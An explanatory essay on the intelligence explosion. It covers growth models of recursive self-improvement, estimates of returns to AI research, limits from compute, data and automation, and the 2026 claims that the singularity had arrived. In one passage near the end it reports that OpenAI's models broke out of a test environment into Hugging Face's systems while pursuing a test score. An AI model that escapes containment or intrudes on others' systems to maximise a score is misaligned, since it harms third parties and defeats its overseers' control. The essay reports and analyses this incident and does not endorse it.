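Nick Bostrom addressed the size and speed of the improvements in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply some of the effort and the system supplies the rest. As the system becomes more intelligent, it contributes more, which creates the feedback.

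A short calculation reproduces Bostrom's example, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18. Let intelligence, I, start at 1. People supply a constant effort of 1, and the system supplies an effort equal to I, so the two contribute equally at the start. The difficulty is k/I, which means that it halves whenever intelligence doubles. If k is 26 months, people working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. With the system helping, the equation is:

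dI/dt = I(1 + I)/k

The blow-up depends heavily on the difficulty falling. If the difficulty stayed at k, the same effort would only triple intelligence in 18 months, and intelligence would eventually grow at an ordinary exponential rate. If the difficulty rose in proportion to intelligence, intelligence would eventually grow linearly.

### The feedback equation

Recent models start from the less favourable assumption that improvements get harder to find. A prominent example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on software, meaning the algorithms, code, data and methods used in AI systems, and holds the stock of computer chips roughly constant. A company can use better software in its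 own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

If AI systems became as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues consider this estimate uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. The estimate divides that figure by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks.

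The model has two quantities, software quality, A, and effective research labour, E:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes the returns to extra labour. Doubling the labour multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if the added researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed workforce, each doubling of software quality divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

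Once AI systems do all the research, the labour depends on the software. The model assumes that they grow in proportion, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this, and writing c for k^λ, gives:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = c · A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than offsets the greater difficulty, so the growth rate rises. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

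In this equation, any r above 1 leads to finite-time blow-up, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the previous one took. If g is the growth rate at the start, the exact solution is:

A(t) = A₀ · [1 − (λ−β) · g · t]^(−1/(λ−β))

The bracket reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at:

T = 1 / [(λ−β) · g]

### A worked date for the blow-up

Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, the averages of published estimates for three areas of AI research, so r is 1.39. They use a doubling time of 4.5 months from software improvements alone, so g is 0.693/4.5, or 0.154 per month. T is then 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months after full automation.

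The table shows how many months software quality takes to grow by each factor in this case and in two others that start at the same pace.

| Growth in software quality | λ = 1.40 (r = 1.39) | λ = 1.01 (r = 1) | λ = 0.9 (r = 0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 4-fold | 7.0 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| 16-fold | 11.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| About 1,000-fold | 15.5 | 45 | 67.5 |
| About a million-fold | 16.6 | 90 | 212 |
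| Infinite | 16.7 | Never | Never |

If λ is 0.9, each doubling takes about 8% longer than the last, so there is no blow-up. Software quality still grows a thousandfold in 5.6 years.

The date depends on what the 4.5 months refers to. In the table, it is the doubling time implied by the starting growth rate. Because growth accelerates from the outset, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. Li and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the blow-up comes at 19 months. Using this second reading, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

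A λ of 1.40 is unusual. The economist Charles Jones, who introduced this kind of equation in 1995, kept λ at or below 1 because researchers get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6. The ratio of the exponents, r, determines whether there is a blow-up, but its timing depends on the difference between them. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.72 also gives an r of 1.39, but the blow-up then comes after about 23 months.

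If r is only slightly above 1, the blow-up comes much later. With β at 1.01 and r at 1.05, it takes nearly eleven years. Li and colleagues fitted a distribution to one published range for r, from 0.73 to 2.09, and looked only at the part above 1. The median time to blow-up was 17.3 months, but 15% of the distribution lay beyond five years. When they had improvements arrive at random moments, the threshold stayed at r = 1, but the model gave a range of possible blow-up dates instead of a single one. They offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

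Chan and colleagues treat the blow-up as the point where the model breaks down, not as a forecast of infinite progress, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can operate only so fast. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. For simplicity, they left shortages of computing power and data out of the equation. Economists have tested such equations mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, whereas a doubling every 4.5 months is growth of more than 500% a year.

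### Why fast growth need not blow up

In the equation above, all growth faster than exponential ends in a blow-up. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is a consequence of raising A to a fixed power. A different equation behaves differently:

dA/dt = A · log(A)

Here the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A, so each doubling is still shorter than the last, but the hundredth takes roughly a hundredth as long as the first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. The result is the double exponential growth that Kurzweil predicted. Ord found that Kurzweil had defended this equation in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. The equation could describe AI research if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose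 with the logarithm of that number, for example because they learned a little from each other's work.

Such equations occupy only a narrow band between exponential growth and blow-up. Ord's more important result concerns the generation time, which is how long one round of recursive self-improvement takes. In the feedback equation, every improvement speeds up research instantly. In practice, developers or AI systems have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so a blow-up is impossible, however fast the gains grow.

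A model with a fixed generation time of three months shows the difference. It uses the same exponents and starting growth rate as before, but research proceeds at a constant pace for three months, after which the software improves by the whole gain at once and the next three months of research begin with the better software.

| Months | Software quality, continuous feedback | Software quality, three-month generations |
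|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 377 | 12.7 |
| 18 | Already infinite | 28 |
| 27 | – | 1,400 |
| 36 | – | 13 million |

Software quality no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still grows much faster than exponentially. The first generation multiplies it by about 1.5 and the twelfth by 58. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for an equation in which research runs continuously but the labour reflects the software of three months earlier. In that equation, the number of digits in A doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run, and A never becomes infinite. Their proof does not cover systems that also have a second, instantaneous feedback.

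Ord shows that a blow-up requires generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations take a finite total time. Solomonoff's computers met this condition, because each doubling took half as long as the one before. The gains in intelligence must also add up without limit, but the individual gains can be tiny. If the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first, the total time is infinite, so there is no blow-up even if each generation multiplies intelligence by a huge factor. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 as long, the total time is about 100 times the length of the first generation, and there is a blow-up even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to intelligence.

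Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the program that surrounds a model in seconds, but that program is a small part of what makes the system capable, so the gains would soon run out. He sketches a trajectory in which progress is at first exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and growth speeds up until the generation time reaches its minimum. Progress is then exponential again, but much faster, and it eventually flattens out as the technology nears its limits.

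Ord stresses that none of this makes recursive self-improvement slow or safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. But the result makes an explosion harder to identify. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, yet it would never blow up if the pattern continued. Measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether a process will blow up, because that depends on the whole future course of the feedback.

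### What quantity would grow

All these equations need a number for how good an AI system is. Chalmers's argument is less demanding, but it too requires that intelligence exists and that people can compare it between systems. After a talk by Chalmers, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper defines all three in relation to human intelligence. He acknowledges there that someone might deny that any single property deserves to be called intelligence, and he assumes a general measure of it to simplify the argument.

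Even if people agreed on how to rank every AI system by intelligence, they would still have to choose a numerical scale. Ord illustrates this with chess. Elo ratings are based on the logarithm of playing strength, where strength is defined by the odds of winning. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, which means their playing strength has grown roughly exponentially. A claim that intelligence is growing exponentially, or faster, may therefore depend as much on the choice of scale as on the machines themselves.

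Finite-time blow-up is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a number becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. But it can still be an artefact of how progress is measured. If engineers measure an AI system by the average time it works before making a mistake, that number becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even though its success rate has only reached 100%. The system would then be perfectly reliable at the tasks in the test, but it would not be infinitely intelligent.

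The feedback equation avoids some of these problems by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence. If A is the amount of work that software gets out of a given computer, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the computer can run, so E = kA is almost simple arithmetic. Ord points out that this describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, in which the workforce grows but its members need not become more intelligent. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the larger workforce could also look for ways to make AI more intelligent.

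Chan and colleagues also consider a version in which better software produces more capable systems instead of more of them. They have to assume that each gain in capability is worth a proportionate number of extra researchers, an assumption that they call potentially questionable and that is much like Chalmers's proportionality thesis. They add that nobody yet knows how A should weigh efficiency against capability. The published estimates of r do not resolve this, because they measure how efficiently developers train AI systems, whereas the size of the automated workforce depends on how efficiently the finished systems run.

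Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates progress in AI's capability from progress in its efficiency. He objects that the standard equation lets quantity make up for any lack of quality. It implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, AI research consists of many tasks that depend on each other. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

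An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for missing progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do become a bottleneck. If tasks depend on each other as much as Tadepalli assumes, AI that could do half of them would raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but developers have to spread the same computing power more thinly across them.

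In this model, people always do some of the work, and an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks quickly enough. But a value of r based on efficiency alone, even one well above 1, would not be enough to show that an explosion will follow.

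## Diminishing returns and other limits on self-improvement

An intelligence explosion requires r, the returns to research effort, to stay above 1 while AI improves many times over. In chip design, farming and medicine, progress has needed more and more research as the easy discoveries ran out. Some estimates of r for AI research are above 1 and others are below it. Even a high r might not be enough if computing power runs short, if some tasks resist automation, or if some steps cannot be sped up.

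### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish to catch go first, and each later catch takes longer. His main example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects AI systems to face the same difficulty, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

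The eighteen-fold fall does not rule out self-improvement, because the same figures imply a high r. When effort and output both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort. To keep Moore's law going, research effort had to grow about eighteen-fold in those 43 years, which is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. Although ideas became much harder to find, a research workforce that grew as fast as the number of transistors on a chip would easily have kept Moore's law going. However, this estimate of r is too high for a workforce alone because, as Chan and colleagues note, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people.

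Other fields look worse. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Regulators became more cautious and clinical trials more expensive, so some of that decline has little to do with scarce ideas. But if improving AI turned out to be more like finding drugs than like shrinking transistors, self-improvement would taper off.

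### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which *Technology Review* published in October 2011. They argued that the more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the "complexity brake". They thought nobody could write software with human-level intelligence without a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and that this understanding would come slowly and irregularly, however fast computers became. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

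Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. To show that software improves too, he cited a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain must be simpler than Allen thought, because the human genome, which contains the instructions for building the brain, compresses to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that much of the brain consists of a few patterns repeated many times.

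Neither of Kurzweil's arguments is very strong. One relies on a single planning problem, which is a small sample of software, and the other overlooks that a short set of instructions can produce something extremely hard to understand. But later developments have weakened Allen's main premise. He and Greaves considered a theory of human thought essential, yet developers built today's language models without one, by training large networks on huge amounts of data. The brake they described could still slow improvements to those models, and researchers can try to measure by how much.

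### Estimates for AI research

The most widely used estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. They estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured output using earlier estimates of how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen, and input by counting the research papers published in each field.

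The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill consider the data poor. Residual connections, a technique used in many language models, draw heavily on computer vision research, but a count of language papers omits that work. For output, they had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates may be too high. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements work well only in very large models, so part of the apparent progress in software may be due to the growth in computing power.

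As a check, Ho and Whitfill also measured input from OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, computing about 3.7-fold and software efficiency about threefold. As continuous growth rates these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Computing power gets about two thirds of the weight, because it took about two thirds of the research budget:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

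A further adjustment in their appendix matters more. In the historical data behind these estimates, researchers and computing power grew together, but a software explosion would add only researchers. If computing power always keeps its two-thirds weight, r must be divided by three. The central estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the top of the range for language models is only 1.07.

Tadepalli models efficiency and capability separately, and his figure for returns on efficiency is also close to 1. He divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff, 0.86, to get 1.07. For capability, he uses a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems: the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. He assumes that a system can do every research task up to that length and none beyond it, and estimates that each doubling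 of the length automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Counting only the growth he attributes to software, he gets returns on capability of 3.45.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both numbers to be above 1, and both are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The simulation is more useful for showing what to measure. An explosion never happened in the fifth of cases with the slowest growth in efficiency, but it happened 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest. The model also assumes there is no shortage of computing power for experiments, though such a shortage may be the most serious limit.

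### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips that a few thousand people use now, many might spend their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on a number economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by thinking harder, for example by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort, however many researchers there are.

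Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. The more a company increases its computing power per employee in response, the more easily computing power can replace employees, and the higher σ is. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

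Whitfill and Wu then assumed that experiments have to be nearly as large as the training runs for the most advanced models. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, even though each calculation became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

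Neither result is reliable. The staff figures include people who do no research. For research computing, Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This weakens the estimate of −0.10 most, because using a fixed ratio means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

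The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, May 2025) concludes that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and check. Chan and colleagues, however, point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. This ability would remove the bottleneck only if researchers kept finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but that number stays the same while the automated workforce grows.

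A ceiling can also be high enough to allow enormous changes. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought sets σ at about 0.83 in a standard formula. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, but that would still fit a year's progress into about twelve days. The result is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing power have equal weight, a σ of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to a factor of two.

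Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the matter by experiment. A company could randomly assign its researchers different amounts of computing power and see how much those with little still discover. However, checking whether their discoveries work in the largest models would require a training run that few organizations can afford.

### Tasks that resist automation

Thorstad also stresses that a process can be held up by its slowest part. A simple formula, known to computer scientists as Amdahl's law, describes the effect. If p is the share of the work that can be sped up, measured by the time it takes now, and s is the factor by which it speeds up:

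overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 days of the work, but the other ten are spent on a test that nobody can shorten.

| Speed-up of the 90 days | Length of the project (days) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 9.9 |

However fast the AI works, the overall speed-up never reaches tenfold, because the test still takes ten days. A speed-up of tenfold or more would require a shorter test.

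The ceiling on the speed-up rises as AI takes over more of the work, from 10 times at 90% to 100 times at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) base their reply on this rise in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*. As Chan and colleagues summarize it, an explosion is possible in principle even if some tasks are never automated, provided that automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow the rest.

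The formula also assumes that a project has to do every task in fixed proportions, but research is sometimes more flexible. A team short of human judgment about which idea to try might use cheap automated labour to try all of them. In Tadepalli's model, where tasks can partly replace one another, automating nine tenths of them raises the ceiling to about 370 times the output of the human researchers alone. If tasks could not replace each other at all, the model's ceiling would be ten times that output, the same as the formula's.

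### Data and waiting time

Language models learned mostly from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Developers have partly overcome this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research quite well, because a system can change a training program, run it and measure the result. It is less suited to biology, where checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

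A shortage of data might leave AI systems improving rapidly at AI research but not at much else. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities. Such an acceleration could go on for some time without bringing the cures or cheap goods that proponents of the singularity promise, because those depend on broader abilities.

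Training a frontier model also takes time, sometimes three months or more. As Ord showed, any fixed minimum time for a round of improvement rules out a blow-up, though not very fast growth. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reply that better algorithms have historically made training and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. That is true, but if software becomes twice as efficient, developers can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, not a better one in half the time. They also already improve models after the main training run, but nobody knows how much improvement that would allow.

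Adding researchers does not necessarily speed up progress. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Trammell objects that standard models ignore this constraint, since they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor.

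He adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. The ceiling rises as people or AI systems find better ways to divide and coordinate the work. If it rises at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology being improved, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises even more slowly, automation could produce faster exponential growth that never turns into an explosion.

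A new copy of an AI researcher has the advantage of already knowing everything the others know, and copies can share code and experimental records without years of education. But they also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to see when additional agents stop helping. There is hardly any evidence so far on when that happens.

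### Physical limits

The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them into the same area takes more energy and produces more heat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad concludes from this that every route to better AI will eventually meet limits in materials, money or physics. New methods may overcome some of these limits, but finding and building those methods takes time, so he expects growth to slow.

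A software explosion would put off the problem, because it would run on existing chips. The fundamental limits on hardware are also much further away than the practical ones. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one operation on 16-bit numbers, more than 200 million times as much. Each operation erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that, but still large.

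Software has its own limits, since every task requires some minimum amount of computation. Thorstad notes that people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades, so the best achievable versions may not be far off. The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* instead assumes that AI could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after it takes over AI research. At the recent pace, that would be 6 to 16 years of progress. Nobody has measured how much room for improvement is left.

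### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting that AI can improve fast enough, for long enough, to cause a singularity. Good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and physical constraints rule out some ways of improving. He adds that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He argues that advocates of the singularity have to make a strong positive case and have failed to do so, though he does not think it is physically impossible.

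Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person to support the idea that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in design ability. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. The example also comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it is poor evidence about what happens after many rounds of self-improvement.

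Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, who suggested that progress might become easy once researchers had emulated a human brain, because they could then simplify the emulation and copy other brains. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but he sees no reason to expect them to continue all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom himself conceded that they might soon bring diminishing returns.

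The estimates of r partly address his objection about ideas, because they allow for rising difficulty and show that it need not prevent an explosion if the research workforce grows fast enough. But they come from a short period in one young field, so they are open to the same criticism as the example of Turing. Even if r is 1.4 today, it might not stay there while software improves a millionfold.

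The newer work does more to confirm that bottlenecks are a serious problem than to resolve it. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ support opposite conclusions, and Ho and Whitfill's own adjustment for computing power lowers r to below 1. There is little disagreement in principle about physical constraints, since advocates accept that growth will end and argue only that the end is far off.

Thorstad's claim about intelligence and computing power looks weaker than it did. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The chess result is partly an effect of the logarithmic Elo scale. Thorstad also challenged advocates to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's task length is a candidate,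 since it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. But computing power grew exponentially too, and Tadepalli attributes slightly less than half of the increase in task length to software.

How much this evidence should change a reader's mind depends on how probable the reader thought the claim was beforehand. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence for it. Someone who starts at 1% and then sees evidence five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should move only to about 5%. Estimates of r that straddle 1 are weaker evidence than that, because they are roughly what one would expect in either case.

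Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, whereas Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress within months. On their figures, AI research would become ten times as fast after software quality had doubled eight or nine times. The evidence leaves that possibility open, and so does Thorstad's argument, since he allows that diminishing returns may do little to stop a short burst of progress. Proponents of the much larger change he disputes have not met the burden of proof.

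Even a short burst would need stronger feedback than AI research seems to have had so far. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without additional people or chips if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since the launch of AI coding agents is 9%, though it has been rising.

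## Whether AI progress is now speeding itself up

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, but several leaders of AI companies announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun. Either the leaders meant something else by "singularity", or they had seen a speed-up that the estimate missed.

### The declarations of 2026

Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* traces statements about the singularity's arrival up to July. On 20 May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal for it. On 22 July Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity". Three days later Sam Altman said almost the same on a podcast, adding that he expected it to be "hugely positive", according to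 ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity was here. Clark (2026) was more cautious when he introduced the text of the lecture in *Import AI 477*, where he used the words "early stages".

Musk and Altman had said similar things before. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recalls that Musk placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity" in February 2025, and that Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". But in the same essay, Altman called what was happening a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI system that rewrites its own code with complete autonomy.

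According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk's evidence in July included AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The writer James Barrat agreed with Altman about the singularity and cited the break-in as proof that AI had escaped human control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University disagreed, because the models had only been pursuing the test score that OpenAI had told them to maximize. Either way, the incident is evidence about control and computer security, and it doesn't show that AI had sped up AI development.

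### How the declarations compare with the definitions

Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass every person at every intellectual activity, so one counterexample shows that it has not arrived. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete, though the researchers need hours or days. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also argues from Good's definition, calls the claim that AI has passed this point "laughable". He and Miles Brundage, who runs an institute for evaluating AI, have drawn up ten tests of human-level ability, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery.

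However, Good's definition is stricter than his argument needs. A machine that could only do AI research could start an intelligence explosion even if it couldn't write a screenplay. A system that fails Marcus's tests is therefore not the machine Good defined, but AI progress may still have begun to speed itself up.

Clark relied on Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that progress would become much more rapid once "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". As examples, Clark noted that AI systems have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, that researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and that AI can increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely. These are signs that AI contributes to frontier research. But Vinge was describing progress driven by superhuman intelligence, and in most of these cases people still chose the problem and judged the answer. Clark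 also placed the general speed-up of science in "the coming years".

Five months earlier, Clark had put the chance of an AI system training a more powerful successor with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Such a system would be closer to Vinge's condition. Clark's two statements are compatible if "singularity" includes the years leading up to that system. But then the word describes a period of fast progress in which people still build the machines, which is less than Vinge predicted.

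Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 is higher still, at a billion times the power of all human intelligence, and none of the four men claimed that machines had reached it. Hassabis's image of foothills fits Kurzweil's account best, because Kurzweil expects continuous progress with no visible boundary.

### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own statement. Altman had said a month earlier that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If OpenAI expects to automate only part of its research in two years' time, then by its own account it does not yet have a machine that designs its successors.

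Bostrom compared the present moment to falling into a black hole. People crossing the event horizon would notice nothing unusual, so feeling no change would not show that they were still outside. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought that current systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning skills after training. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares using them to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. The objection is substantive because a researcher who forgets each project cannot build on it. Developers can partly work around this by giving an agent written notes or by training the next model on its predecessor's work, but with the second method each round of learning takes as long as a round of training.

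Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. That is true of Musk and Altman, but less so of Clark, who quoted a definition and then applied it loosely. Marcus also noted that people can still switch the systems off, and that companies such as Klarna, a payments firm, have boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. The first point is about control, and the second is about how well AI does ordinary office work. Neither measures the speed of AI research, so they are weak support for his forecast that no singularity will come this decade.

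Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", although he had said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived. He can accept that machines are impressive and still reject the prediction of a singularity, as can Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who said that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

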